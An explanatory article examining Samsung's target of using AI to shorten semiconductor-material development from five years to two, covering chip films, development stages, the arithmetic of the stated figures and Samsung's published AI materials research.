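# Samsung's target of developing new chip materials in two years with AI

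## What new chip materials are and why they take years

A semiconductor chip is a stack of thin films on a slice of silicon called a wafer. Some films conduct electricity, some insulate, and some switch between the two. The manufacturer shapes them into lines, holes and pillars that can be as small as a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Developing a new chip material means finding a better substance for one of these films and making it work with the others. In October 2026, a researcher at Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory and processor chips, said the company aims to use AI to cut this process from five years to two, with at least five times as many promising candidates and over 80% fewer experiments. Whether that is plausible depends largely on why the process now takes five years.

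### Where the materials sit

For decades chips improved mainly because manufacturers made the same structures smaller. In a keynote to the Korean Ceramic Society on 2 October 2026, Koo Bong-jin, a senior Samsung specialist with the rank of Master, argued that shrinking alone no longer improves chips enough, and that each change in the transistor's shape now requires new materials and new ways of depositing them. 황 (2026) reported the talk, which covered the chip almost part by part, in *삼성전자 "AI 반도체 미세화, 다시 소재로"⋯유전체·신소재 중요성 커져*.

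A transistor is a switch. Current enters at the source, crosses the channel and leaves at the drain, and a voltage on the gate opens or closes the channel. The channel is nearly always silicon. Koo said Samsung is considering oxide channels, such as indium gallium zinc oxide (IGZO), for DRAM, a computer's working memory, in case silicon channels cannot keep shrinking.

A dielectric, or insulating material, separates a transistor's gate from its channel. The gate and channel act like the two plates of a capacitor, with capacitance C = kε₀A/d, where A is the area, d the thickness of the dielectric, ε₀ a physical constant and k the material's dielectric constant. For decades the dielectric was silicon dioxide, which has a k of 3.9. As transistors shrank, manufacturers thinned it to keep the capacitance up, until electrons began to tunnel through it. *Hysteresis in Lanthanide Aluminum Oxides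 Observed by Fast Pulse CV Measurement* puts the limit at about 1.4 nanometres and dates the replacement of silicon dioxide to the 45-nanometre generation of chips. The replacements, high-k dielectrics, can be thicker for the same capacitance. Engineers compare them by equivalent oxide thickness, d × 3.9/k, which is the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance.

DRAM poses a similar problem. Each cell stores a bit as charge on a small capacitor, and the chip must keep refreshing the charge because it leaks away. The formula leaves three ways to hold the capacitance steady as the cell shrinks: more area, a thinner dielectric or a higher k (*Emerging Applications for High K Materials in VLSI Technology*). Manufacturers have already gained area by building the capacitors as tall cylinders. There is also little room left to thin the dielectric. *Effect of Plasma Excitation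 Mode on Rutile TiO2 MIM Capacitors* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes today's standard sandwich of zirconium and aluminium oxides as close to its physical limit. That leaves raising k, and Koo named capacitor materials as a main task for DRAM.

The wires between transistors are copper, which loses its advantage as the wires narrow. An electron travels about 39 nanometres on average in copper before it scatters, compared with about 6.7 in ruthenium, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (Maeng, Lim and colleagues, 2026). In a wire much thinner than that distance, electrons keep hitting the surfaces and the boundaries between the metal's small crystals, so narrowing raises copper's resistance more than ruthenium's. Copper also needs a barrier layer to keep its atoms from drifting into the surrounding insulation,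 and this layer does not shrink with the wire. *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020) assumes a layer 2.3 nanometres thick on each side wall for copper and 0.3 for ruthenium. A line 10 nanometres wide then has room for 5.4 nanometres of copper or 9.4 of ruthenium.

Koo said that copper is no longer the best material at a width of 10 nanometres, and that Samsung is looking at ruthenium and other metals. Published crossover points fall on both sides of that width. In the 2020 calculation, the alternatives outperform copper below a line width of about 21 nanometres, whereas *Thickness dependence of the resistivity of Platinum group metal thin films* (2017) reports that ruthenium's resistivity drops below copper's only in films thinner than about 5 nanometres. The two results are compatible because the calculation includes the space taken by the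 jacket and the resistivity comparison does not.

The insulation between the wires needs a low k, unlike the capacitor, because two neighbouring wires form an unwanted capacitor that delays signals and wastes power. Samsung uses porous films of silicon, oxygen and carbon (SiOC, or SiCOH in much of the literature, since the films also contain hydrogen). The pores hold air or vacuum, with a k of about 1, so more pores lower the film's k but also weaken it. Koo said that as k falls the material becomes fragile, sticks less well and suffers more damage in processing. *Amorphous boron nitride as a low-k dielectric for next-generation BEOL interconnects* (Baek, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives a stiffness of about 4.3 gigapascals for porous SiCOH, against about 50 for the dense boron nitride it reviews as a possible successor. According to the paper, when the manufacturer etches the porous film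 with a plasma (an electrically excited gas), reactive particles enter the pores, break off the carbon groups and leave behind groups that soak up water, which raises k. A film grown with the right k can therefore lose it a few process steps later.

### The stages of development

Companies draw the lines between stages differently, but the work runs roughly as follows.

| Stage | Mostly | A typical failure |
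|---|---|---|
| Choosing a composition | Computation and expert judgement | The attractive property comes with a disqualifying one |
| Finding a precursor | Experiment, some computation | The molecule decomposes too early or leaves residue |
| Growing a film | Experiment | Wrong crystal form, gaps, uneven thickness |
| Measuring it | Experiment | Defects appear that the growth conditions caused |
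| Building test devices | Experiment | The device leaks or resists too much |
| Integrating with neighbouring steps | Experiment, and waiting for wafers | Later heat, plasma or polishing ruins the film |
| Qualification | Waiting, during stress tests | The material wears out too soon |
| Supply | Waiting, while suppliers scale up | Purity varies from batch to batch |

A precursor is the chemical, usually delivered as a vapour, from which a film grows on the wafer. Qualification is the testing that shows a material works reliably, in volume, within a full manufacturing process. The stages do not always run in order, because a late failure sends the work back to an early one. *From Basics to Frontiers* (2023) describes an example in low-k insulation, where damage during processing led chemists to redesign the precursor. The new precursor replaced some of the film's silicon–oxygen–silicon bridges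 with silicon–carbon–silicon ones, which withstand the damage better.

### What a computer can settle at the start

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's energy and properties. Tracking every electron's interaction with every other is infeasible, so DFT works with the density of the electron cloud instead and calculates the energy of a given arrangement of atoms. Comparing energies shows which arrangements are stable, and further steps give properties such as stiffness or conductivity. One term in the energy has no known exact form, so users must choose an approximation, which introduces errors in results such as the spacing between atoms. The amount of computing required is a harder limit. Wines and Choudhary (2024), of the US standards institute NIST, note in *CHIPS-FF* that it grows with the cube of the number of electrons,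 so ten times as many electrons require a thousand times as much computing. A handful of atoms is enough to describe a perfect crystal because its structure repeats. But devices depend on features such as missing atoms, surfaces and boundaries between materials, which take a much larger block of atoms to model, and Wines and Choudhary consider DFT too computationally demanding for surveying such blocks in large numbers.

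The ruthenium search by Maeng and colleagues is a fair example of what this stage delivers. They took 2,106 ruthenium compounds from a public database and kept the 805 that were metallic, stable or nearly stable, and simple in structure. For each, they computed how much its resistance would rise in a narrow wire and how firmly its atoms hold together, a proxy for durability under current. They allowed candidates to fall up to 20% short of copper on either measure, and 61 passed. Chemists had already made 14 of the 61. Several of the others contain technetium, which is radioactive, and two of the 14 contain uranium. A search like this can rule out about two thousand compounds with little effort, but it only produces a list of candidates to try, most of which nobody has yet made in any form.

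Even pure ruthenium, which is easy to make, behaves differently as a film than as a computed crystal. In *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026), the same group calculated how well thin slabs of the metal conduct. A bare slab conducted better as it got thinner, while a slab with oxygen on its surfaces conducted worse. A real wire's conductivity lies somewhere between the two, depending on what touches the wire. The calculation also left out grain boundaries.

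Grain boundaries strongly affect a metal's resistance, as an experiment by Samsung's central research institute SAIT, the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and MIT showed in *Science* in August 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *GIST-삼성-MIT, Ru에 탄소원자 5개 첨가로 반도체 배선 "저항 혁명"*, the team added about five carbon atoms per thousand to ruthenium and heated the film to 450°C. The carbon moved to the grain boundaries and escaped as gas, which left room for the grains to grow from about 13 to 91.7 nanometres across. An 8-nanometre film then had a resistivity of 11.2 microohm-centimetres, 29% below that of a film without carbon. The untreated film must therefore have been near 15.8, about twice the 7.8 of bulk ruthenium, even though both have the same formula and crystal structure. In finished narrow lines, the carbon cut resistance by 45.4%. Adding more carbon spoiled the alignment of the grains.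 A calculation on a perfect crystal could not have produced this recipe, because a perfect crystal has no grain boundaries.

### Titanium dioxide, from formula to capacitor

Titanium dioxide is a candidate for the DRAM capacitor, and work by Jang and colleagues at Tech University of Korea takes it through most of the early stages. Its advantage is a high dielectric constant (k), which is 80 to 100 or more in the crystal form called rutile. Its band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, is only about 3.0 electronvolts, which leads to leakage. Rutile is also hard to produce, because at the low temperatures chipmakers prefer, titanium dioxide tends to form anatase, which has a lower k.

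They used an existing compound as the precursor, titanium tetraisopropoxide, which is a titanium atom surrounded by four organic groups. A good precursor has to evaporate without falling apart, react with the surface and then shed its organic groups completely. The choice of precursor can change the film even when the film's formula stays the same. Baek and colleagues cite boron nitride films with a k of 2.58 when grown from borazine and 3.12 when grown from ammonia borane, a large difference for an insulator between wires.

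Jang and colleagues grew the film by atomic layer deposition (ALD), which adds material roughly one atomic layer at a time by alternating gas pulses. The precursor gas sticks to the surface until it has filled every free site, which makes the growth self-limiting. A purge clears out the rest, and oxygen, excited into a plasma, turns the attached molecules into oxide before the cycle repeats. The team had to find the timing by trial. Precursor pulses shorter than one second did not fill the surface, and after purges shorter than five seconds, leftover vapour could react in the wrong place, so growth was no longer self-limiting. At the settings they chose, each cycle added about 0.045 nanometres. A 15-nanometre film therefore needs some 330 cycles, and the precursor half of those cycles alone lasts about half an hour. One film takes an afternoon at most. Development takes much longer because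 each change of temperature, pulse, plasma or underlying layer requires another film.

The underlying layer also needed its own development project. Rutile grows readily on ruthenium dioxide, whose crystal has the same structure and nearly the same spacing, but only if the ruthenium dioxide is well crystallised. The layer came out as plain ruthenium metal when grown in pure argon, and had almost no crystal order when grown at room temperature with enough oxygen. A good template required three parts oxygen to seven parts argon and a temperature of 300°C. The titanium dioxide then formed rutile on it even at 180°C.

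The group then used X-rays to determine the films' crystal form, electron microscopes to examine the boundaries between layers, and a probe to measure roughness. It compared igniting the plasma in the chamber, where ions strike the growing film, with igniting it elsewhere and piping in only the reactive fragments. The two films measured similarly. Both were rutile, and the share of titanium atoms in the chemical state associated with missing oxygen was 29.5% in one and 27.3% in the other.

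The two films performed differently in test capacitors, which were 200 micrometres across with ruthenium on top. Their dielectric constants (k) were similar, at about 97 and 100, but at 0.8 volts and a thickness of 15 nanometres, the film grown with the plasma in the chamber leaked 80 times as much as the other. The better film leaked 1.76 × 10⁻⁶ amperes per square centimetre, less than a tenth as much as earlier titanium dioxide capacitors with a similar k. But *A review on morphotropic phase boundary in fluorite-structure hafnia towards DRAM technology* gives the DRAM requirement as 10⁻⁷, about 18 times lower. The 15-nanometre film was also the thickest in the series. At 6 nanometres, where the capacitance is much higher, leakage rose to about 3 amperes per square centimetre, some thirty million times the limit. The material is therefore not yet usable as a DRAM dielectric, even though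 it has an excellent k, a working precursor, a sound growth recipe and the right crystal form.

### Integration, qualification and supply

Tests on a flat disc thousands of times wider than a memory cell reveal little about how a material will behave in a tall, narrow capacitor surrounded by other films. Integration means growing the material in its real shape and making it work with the manufacturing steps before and after it. Titanium dioxide is difficult to integrate because DRAM makers commonly use titanium nitride electrodes. *Low‐Voltage and High‐k Properties of Bilayer HZO Capacitors* notes that the very high-k oxides crystallise poorly on these electrodes and form unstable boundaries with them, so adopting titanium dioxide would also mean adopting a new electrode. Koo said that a manufacturer using ruthenium wiring must similarly pattern it accurately, connect it to the copper that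 remains elsewhere in the chip, and show that it lasts. Samsung is also developing DRAM with vertically stacked cells, and Koo warned that voids can form in it where the dielectric fails to fill a space.

Much of the delay at this stage comes from limited access to patterned wafers, which already carry the fine structures that a film has to cover. A wafer can take two or three months to pass through a full production line, and the firms that make precursors do not own such lines, so they depend on the chipmaker for these wafers. *삼성전자 “소부장 협력사 상생”…패턴 웨이퍼 늘린다* (권, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Samsung planned to give its Korean suppliers more patterned wafers, for a wider range of work, which also means sharing more process data. The plan, which does not involve AI, could well shorten development.

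Qualification is the hardest step to shorten. According to the review of hafnia capacitors, DRAM needs an endurance of 10¹⁶ charge-discharge cycles, while reported hafnia films reach roughly 10¹¹. Running 10¹⁶ cycles would take over 300 years at a million cycles a second, and almost four months at a billion. Engineers therefore stress the devices with higher voltage or temperature and extrapolate, which works only if the material fails the same way under stress as in use. A promising film can remain unqualified for years. Amorphous boron nitride drew attention with a paper in *Nature* in 2020, but Baek and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still find no data from the standard accelerated moisture test. They call for work on adhesion, residual stress and reliability in patterned structures before the material can be considered for products. Better prediction could keep weak materials out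 of such tests, but it would not make the tests run faster.

The last stage is supply, which also bears on what counts as a new material. *삼성전자 DS, 협력사 1000명과 AI 반도체 기술 공유* (권, 2026) reports remarks by Kim Yun-ho, who heads materials technology for Samsung's contract chipmaking business, at a company seminar for about 1,000 supplier employees on 10 November 2026. Kim said that functional materials of unprecedented quality and purity are also new materials, and that developing them requires close work with suppliers. The films described above support Kim's point. Half a percent of carbon nearly halved the resistance of ruthenium lines. In boron nitride grown from boron trichloride, oxygen can replace leftover chlorine, which raises k. At these dimensions, a trace of another substance changes the properties for which the manufacturer chose the material. A purer grade of a familiar precursor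 therefore has to go through film growth, test devices and qualification again, much as an unfamiliar one would, though it skips the search for a composition. An AI system that proposes new compounds has little to offer such a project, so any help would have to come from software that improves purification or growth conditions.

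## What Samsung announced and what its three figures imply

Choi Young-sang (최영상), who like Koo holds the rank of Master at Samsung Electronics, presented the target on 26 October 2026 at a symposium on AI safety and governance in Seoul. The Korea Industry Alliance Forum (KIAF), an alliance of Korean industry associations, hosted the event. Edaily's *삼성 “AI로 반도체 신물질 개발 5년→2년 줄인다”* (2026) reports that Choi described cutting development time from five years to two as a goal. The headline omits that qualification and states that Samsung is cutting the time.

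STAR Market Daily's *三星计划借助AI缩短芯片材料研发周期* (2026), published in Chinese the same afternoon, quotes Choi directly and credits the South Korean news agency Yonhap. Choi says Samsung plans to use AI to shorten the research and development of new semiconductor materials from five years to two, and to raise the number of promising candidates more than fivefold. A candidate is a material that calculation or expert judgement marks as worth making and testing. The Chinese phrase for the increase is slightly ambiguous and can also mean a rise *by* five times, to six times the old number.

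The Chinese item also describes Choi as the head of Samsung's research institute SAIT, which is probably a translation error. 박 (2026), in *블랙홀 수학부터 AI 서버 병목까지…삼성, 우수 연구자 10명 첫 시상*, names Park Hong-geun as SAIT's head at a Samsung research forum ten days later, and Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Retains Younghyun Jeon as Memory Chief... Leaping Toward an "AI-Driven Company"* had already reported that the institute's new leader would start in January 2026. Choi may well work at SAIT without running it. Choi's rank of Master is still senior. SEMICON Korea's *Youn Joung Cho*, a speaker profile of another Samsung Master, translates it as "VP of Technology".

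The figure of over 80% fewer experiments is less well sourced than the other two. It does not appear in the quotation in STAR Market Daily, and no report found so far gives it in Choi's own words. It is therefore unknown whether the figure refers to experiments per candidate, per project or per finished material, and the calculations below that use it are no more reliable than the figure.

### What the statement leaves open

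The quotation gives no start or end point for either the five years or the two. If the period ends when a film works in a test device, it consists mostly of computing and laboratory work, where AI can help most. If it ends at mass production, it also includes integration, qualification and the supplier's scale-up, where much of the time is spent waiting. The phrase "research and development cycle" in the Chinese item fits the earlier end point somewhat better, but companies use such terms loosely, and this one is a translation.

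It is also unclear which projects took five years. KED Global reported in June 2023 that Samsung's chip division and SAIT planned to apply AI to the development of chip materials, among other tasks. A five-year project that finished in October 2026 would have begun in October 2021, about 20 months before that report, so its later stages could already have used some AI. If Choi's five years describes older projects, Samsung may already have achieved part of the saving. If it describes recent ones, the reduction to two years has to come from AI that works better than what Samsung has used so far. It is unclear, too, whether the two numbers are averages. Comparing an average of five years with a best case of two would make the improvement look larger than it is.

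The quotation has no deadline either. A two-year project that began on the day of the talk would end in October 2028. Samsung could claim a success before then only by counting a project already under way, and one fast project would not show that two years had become normal.

Two years could be ambitious for one semiconductor material and unremarkable for another, so the difficulty of the target also depends on what the term covers. SEMI's *Seongjun Park, PhD, Samsung Electronics*, a 2022 profile of the executive who then led Samsung's materials development team, lists the team's products, including photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that carry the pattern), precursors, cleaning and polishing chemicals, etch gases and wafers. A capacitor dielectric stays in the chip for life, so its qualification includes endurance tests that a cleaning chemical, which is removed from the wafer after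 use, does not need. Kim Yun-ho's broader definition, which 권 reported, would add purer grades of known substances to the list.

The symposium was about safety and governance, but the quotation doesn't mention either, or methods, data or the security of trade secrets. Samsung's hiring gives a hint about the data. In *삼성전자, 반도체에 AI 더 입힌다…전문가 2명 임원 영입*, 박 (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company recruited Han Bo-hyung, a deep-learning specialist, to lead work on AI models for chip research, and Han Tae-rin, a former engineering manager at Meta, to put the chip division's data into a form that AI can use directly. Samsung said one of its aims was to shorten chip development. The second appointment suggests that much of the data still needed preparation ten weeks before Choi's talk. That matters for materials because a model can learn from failed film recipes only if somebody recorded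 them consistently.

### The time target

Going from 60 months to 24 is a cut of 60%, so the project as a whole has to run 2.5 times as fast. Cutting experiments by 80% leaves a fifth of them, a factor of 5, which sounds like twice the improvement that the time target needs. But a saving in one part of a project shortens only that part. Let s be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that share becomes. If the stages follow one another, the new total in months is

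T = 60 × (1 − s + s/k)

Here 1 − s is the share that AI does not speed up, and s/k is what remains of the rest after the speedup. The relation is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

If a fifth of the experiments take a fifth of the time, k is 5 and the formula becomes 60 − 48s, which equals 24 when s is 0.75. Experiments would therefore need to have taken 45 of the original 60 months. With AI they would take 9, and all other work would have to fit into the remaining 15. Even if AI made the experiments instantaneous, they would need to have taken at least 36 of the original 60 months for the total to fall to 24.

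| Share of the time that AI speeds up (s) | Total if that share runs 5 times faster | Total if that share takes no time | Speed-up (k) needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.8 months | 36 months | Out of reach |
| 50% | 36 months | 30 months | Out of reach |
| 60% | 31.2 months | 24 months | Infinite |
| 75% | 24 months | 15 months | 5 |
| 90% | 16.8 months | 6 months | 3 |
| 100% | 12 months | 0 months | 2.5 |

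The result is very sensitive to s, which is unknown for Samsung. If s is 90%, the experiments need to run only three times as fast, but if it is 50%, no speed-up is enough. Over much of this range, the stage Samsung aims to reach in two years therefore matters more than the quality of the AI. A share of 75% or more is easy to believe if the project ends with a working test device. It is much harder to believe if the project ends in mass production, because s covers only the work that AI shortens, which excludes experiments such as stress tests on finished capacitors.

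Some of the remaining time is also outside Samsung's control. In remarks Edaily published on the day of Choi's talk, KIAF's chair, Chung Man-ki, argued that AI adoption by individual large companies may have a limited effect on Korean industry because supply chains tie those companies to many smaller ones. In a materials project, the months a precursor maker spends learning to produce a chemical in volume are part of 1 − s, unless the precursor maker gets faster too.

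A recent Samsung result illustrates how little a very large k can do when s is small. *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"* (박, 2026) reports a 9 November talk by Lee Seong-yeop of Samsung's semiconductor research centre, whose group used AI tools from the chipmaker Nvidia to predict how heat spreads through a chip and how the chip deforms. A calculation that took about a day on ordinary processors now takes between tens of seconds and about a minute on graphics processors. Lee put the speedup at 1,000 to nearly 4,000 times. Suppose a five-year materials project needed 60 such calculations, one after another. They would now take an hour or less instead of two months, but the project would still last 58 months.

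That is too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers who can run a calculation in a minute will run far more than 60 of them, and may catch a design that would have warped or overheated before they make it. Each production-line trial they avoid saves two or three months, which is longer than all the calculations originally took. The largest benefit of faster computing may therefore be fewer trials later in development.

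### How fewer experiments translate into time

The assumption that a fifth of the experiments take a fifth of the time is doubtful, because experiments differ so much in length. For example, a hypothetical project might grow 500 films, one per working day, and then run 12 trials on patterned wafers, one after another, each taking three months on the production line. At 250 working days a year, the film growths would take 24 months and the wafer trials 36, for a total of 60 months.

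If AI made 410 of the film growths unnecessary but left the wafer trials unchanged, the number of experiments would drop from 512 to 102. That is a cut of just over 80%, which meets Samsung's target for experiments. But the project would still take 40 months, because the speed-up of about 5.6 applies only to the film growths, which made up 40% of the original time. To finish within two years, the team would also have to cut the wafer trials from 12 to 6, which would bring the total to about 22 months.

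Halving the wafer trials is much harder than cutting the number of film growths, even though it removes only six experiments. To replace a film growth, a model has to predict how a change in temperature or gas pulse will affect one film, and the team can check its predictions every day. Replacing a wafer trial requires predicting how the film will behave in a deep, narrow structure after the heat, plasma and polishing of later steps. The team gets those results only a few times a year, so a model has little data to learn from. A company could truthfully report an 80% reduction in experiments without having made any progress on wafer trials, which take the longest.

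Running experiments side by side weakens the link further. A laboratory that tests 100 recipes in monthly batches of 20 finishes in five months. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose each next experiment, weighing predicted performance against uncertainty. It might find an equally good recipe after 20 experiments, but if it picks four at a time and waits a month for each set of results, it also needs five months. The laboratory saves the chemicals and machine time for 80 recipes, but no calendar time. It could use the free machines for a second project, which would be valuable to Samsung but would not shorten the first. The number of experiments also depends on what a laboratory counts as one, since a single wafer can carry many test capacitors.

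Fewer late failures would offer a more favourable route to two years. The formula leaves out the repeated attempts that these failures cause. Suppose a complete attempt takes two years and succeeds 40% of the time. A project then needs 2.5 attempts on average, or five years. At an 80% success rate the average would fall to two and a half years, and at 100% to two, without any stage running faster. This example somewhat overstates the gain, because a failed attempt often ends before the full two years. It still suggests that the best hope of meeting the target lies more in choosing materials that do not fail late than in speeding up the search for them.

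### Five times the candidates on a fifth of the experiments

If the figures for candidates and experiments describe the same search, the average number of experiments per candidate falls to one twenty-fifth of its previous level, because five times as many candidates share a fifth as many experiments (1/5 ÷ 5). Both targets are worded as "more than", so the true fraction would be smaller. If the invented project above started with 20 candidates, it ran about 26 experiments on each. With 100 candidates and 102 experiments, it can run about one on each.

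One experiment is not enough to judge a chip material. Jang and colleagues had to find their titanium dioxide recipe by trial and error, and a single attempt could easily have produced the wrong crystal form. A laboratory that tried each of the 100 candidates only once would reject good materials because it had used the wrong recipe. The two targets are therefore implausible together if Samsung plans to test every candidate.

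The figures are compatible if the team rejects most candidates by computation. It would compute the properties of its 100 candidates, rank them and take perhaps five into the laboratory, with about 20 experiments each. The average would still be one experiment per candidate, but the materials that reached the laboratory would get nearly as thorough a test as before.

The result then depends on how good the ranking is. If one in 20 candidates is usable on both the old list and the new one, the old project found its one good material by testing all 20. The new list of 100 has five good ones, but a team that tested five at random would have only a 23% chance of including any of them. To raise that to 90%, the ranking would have to increase each pick's chance of being usable from 5% to about 37%, roughly sevenfold, assuming the picks are independent. That is a demanding requirement, and adding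 candidates does not meet it by itself.

Extra candidates may not be as good as the old ones. A looser cut-off in the ruthenium search by Maeng and colleagues would have let more compounds through, but they would have been the weakest on the list. Anyone can produce five times as many candidates by loosening the cut-off or starting from a larger database, so this is the easiest of Samsung's three figures to reach and the least informative. It would be more informative if Samsung kept the standard fixed and reported how many candidates later worked as films.

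If the 80% cut instead refers to experiments per candidate, the total number of experiments stays the same, because five times as many candidates would each get a fifth as many experiments. That is a modest demand on the AI, since each material would still get several tests. But the time target becomes much harder to meet, because the laboratory would have to run as many experiments in 24 months as it used to run in 60. It would need more equipment, more automation or shorter tests.

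If the 80% instead refers to the whole project, the laboratory can run half as many experiments per month, because it has a fifth of the experiments to do in two fifths of the time. But candidates would have to arrive 12.5 times as fast, since there would be five times as many in two fifths of the time. Under this reading, Samsung's plan moves most of the selection work from the laboratory to the computer and leaves twice as much calendar time, on average, for each remaining experiment. That would suit a project whose remaining experiments are mostly slow, such as wafer trials.

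The figures may also come from different kinds of work. A search for new precursor molecules could yield five times as many candidates while a separate effort to tune film growth needs 80% fewer runs. In that case, the one twenty-fifth figure would not apply to any actual laboratory work. Both savings could be real without adding up to a two-year project, because a faster search for one material doesn't speed up the work of growing another.

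## What Samsung has shown of its own AI research

Choi's talk set targets, so any evidence that Samsung can reach them has to come from the company's other work. The most detailed sources are two research papers from 2023, which describe methods that outsiders can check. Samsung's talks and press statements from 2025 and 2026 give much less detail about how the company obtained its numbers.

### A benchmark on two familiar materials

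A machine-learned force field is a model that is trained on DFT results and predicts the forces between atoms far faster than DFT does. Kim, Na and colleagues, all at SAIT, tested ten such models on two chip-film materials in *Benchmark of Machine Learning Force Fields for Semiconductor Simulations*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They wanted large simulations to replace some of the trial and error in development, a motive close to Choi's. Chipmakers already use both materials, so the paper tests a method and does not search for new ones.

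| | Silicon nitride | Hafnium oxide |
|---|---|---|
| Use in chips | Stores charge in flash memory | High-k dielectric |
| DFT simulation conditions | 110 | 60 |
| Atoms in each DFT simulation | 16 to 510 | 96 |
| Snapshots of the atoms | 84,463 | 160,000 |
| Computing time | 36,556 hours | 19,341 hours |
| Atoms in the later test simulations | 1,296 to 2,835 | 2,592 to 3,456 |

Producing the data, including two further sets of unfamiliar structures that the team kept out of training, took about 61,000 hours of processing on Nvidia V100 graphics processors, or seven years' work for a single processor. For hafnium oxide, each snapshot took about seven minutes of DFT. Once trained, most of the models needed roughly 20 to 70 milliseconds for the same 96 atoms on the same type of processor, making them about 6,000 to 20,000 times faster. They also made larger simulations possible. The biggest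 hafnium oxide test had 36 times as many atoms as the training examples. DFT would have needed about 47,000 times as much computing for each step, because the computing it needs grows with the cube of the system's size.

A fast model is only useful if it predicts forces accurately. The team first scored each model by adding its typical error in energy per atom to its typical error in force, and DimeNet++ did best. The team then used the models to predict properties, including how atoms arrange themselves at high temperature, how stiff the material is and what volume it settles at. On unfamiliar hafnium oxide structures, DimeNet++ did much worse at predicting volume. GemNet-dT, which also had very small errors in energy and force, did much worse on both volume and stiffness. Volume affects the stress in a film, so an engineer who chose a model by its force errors could badly misjudge whether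 a film would crack or peel.

In high-temperature simulations of hafnium oxide with a model called Allegro, two hafnium atoms that came too close attracted each other instead of repelling, and the simulation broke down. Kim and colleagues trace this to the training data. The silicon nitride set included dense blocks of pure silicon and pure nitrogen, which gave the models examples of atoms at short distances, but the hafnium oxide set had nothing similar. Allegro's lead researcher later told the team that updated settings gave smaller errors, so the model's poor ranking was partly due to its configuration.

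More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the models' errors barely changed when the team trained them on the full hafnium oxide training set instead of 80% of it. The models needed more varied examples. This is a problem when looking for new materials, because the search involves arrangements of atoms that the training data covers poorly or not at all.

The benchmark also compares the models with DFT rather than with real films, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce DFT's errors too. Nobody grew a film for the paper, and none of the properties it tests is electrical. A force field could therefore pass every test and still miss the leakage that makes Jang and colleagues' titanium dioxide capacitors unusable in DRAM.

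### Newer tools for materials

In the same paper, SAIT's researchers said they would soon release data on hafnium combined with silicon and oxygen, and with zirconium and oxygen. The second combination is a candidate for DRAM capacitors. They also planned further sets and listed a dozen elements as examples, including the ingredients of low-k insulators. Ruthenium, titanium, indium and zinc are not on the list, so the plan as stated did not cover ruthenium wiring or the IGZO channels that Koo described. NequIP, force-field software made by outside developers, has a built-in loader for both of the original data sets.

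A more recent paper deals with film growth, where much of the trial and error takes place. In *Atomic-Scale Mechanisms of SiO2 Plasma-Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition Revealed by Molecular Dynamics*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a force field to simulate how silicon dioxide builds up from a plasma. The work is only indirectly Samsung's, through partial funding from Samsung Display, the group's screen maker, and silicon dioxide is the industry's oldest dielectric. But a good simulation of growth could save a laboratory some of the runs that Jang and colleagues needed to find their pulse and purge times.

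Samsung is also speeding up its in-house software. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Showcases AI-Driven Semiconductor Engineering Research and Collaboration with NVIDIA*, an account of an Nvidia event in Seoul in November 2026, describes two projects in materials research. In one, Samsung is adding an Nvidia library to sMOL, its platform for DFT calculations on molecules. In the other, it is exploring ways to train and run AI models that work at the level of atoms faster. The Nvidia library for the second project is built for equivariant models, in which the predicted forces rotate with the atoms. In SAIT's benchmark, these models generally had a smaller gap between their errors on training data and on new data.

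sMOL may be the more useful of the two for finding precursors, since a precursor is a molecule. DFT can estimate how strongly a molecule's organic groups hold on to its metal atom, which affects whether it falls apart too early or leaves residue in the film. Faster calculations would let chemists screen more molecules in this way, which could help with Samsung's target of five times as many candidates. Only growing films would show whether the extra candidates were any good.

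According to *Research Areas*, Samsung's web page about SAIT's work, the institute also has models that predict how new channel materials, wiring metals and dielectrics will perform. Koo covered nearly the same parts of the chip. The page gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether the models rank candidates well enough to replace experiments. It also mentions a procedure for introducing new materials that aims to keep them compatible with current manufacturing. This procedure may matter more than the models if late failures are the main reason projects take five years.

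### A robot that refines chemical recipes

Samsung has also used AI in a real laboratory. *AI-driven robotic chemist for autonomous synthesis of organic molecules* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Synbot. A chemist gives it a target molecule. The software plans a series of reactions and chooses the conditions, and a robot carries them out in batch reactors, the closed vessels that ordinary chemistry laboratories use. The software then uses the results to adjust the recipe and tries again. Laboratories that work this way are called self-driving. The team reported recipes for three organic compounds, with conversion rates (the share of the starting material that reacts) above those in existing references.

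This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the robot made actual substances. It bears only indirectly on Samsung's target for experiments, because a higher conversion rate shows only that the final recipe was better. To show an 80% reduction in experiments, the team would have to count how many reactions Synbot and a human chemist each needed to reach the same conversion rate.

A robot can save time even if it runs as many experiments as a chemist, because it can work at night. If a chemist runs two reactions a day and a robot runs six, a recipe that takes 60 reactions to develop is ready in 10 days instead of 30. In that case, Synbot would reduce the time spent on chemistry but would meet neither of Samsung's other targets.

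It is uncertain how much of this carries over to chip materials. Synbot starts with a molecule that someone has already chosen, so it doesn't propose new candidates. It could help make precursors for testing, but many precursors contain metals and react with air or moisture, so they would require different handling. Growing a film is a separate task, done in a vacuum chamber on a surface whose condition affects the result, and Ha and colleagues did not set out to address it.

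### Simulating heat and deformation

Lee Seong-yeop's simulations of heat and deformation use PhysicsNeMo, an Nvidia toolkit for building AI models of physical systems. The simulations now run up to nearly 4,000 times faster. 박 reported that Lee's group divides a large area into small regions, predicts the temperature and deformation of each, and combines the results.

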